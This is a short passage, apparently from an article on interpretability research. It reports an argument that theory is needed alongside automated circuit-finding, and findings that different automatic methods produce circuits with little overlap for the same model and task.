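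Trott argues that laws would still be needed even if software could find the circuits in each new model automatically, because researchers would need a theory to describe how thousands of circuits resemble one another and differ. Existing automatic methods can also produce very different circuits for the same model. When Li and Subramani used two methods on the same task and model, the resulting circuits shared on average only 23% of the parts that appeared in either. Circuits that one of these methods found for two different tasks shared 56%. A catalogue built with such methods could easily record differences between methods as differences between models.
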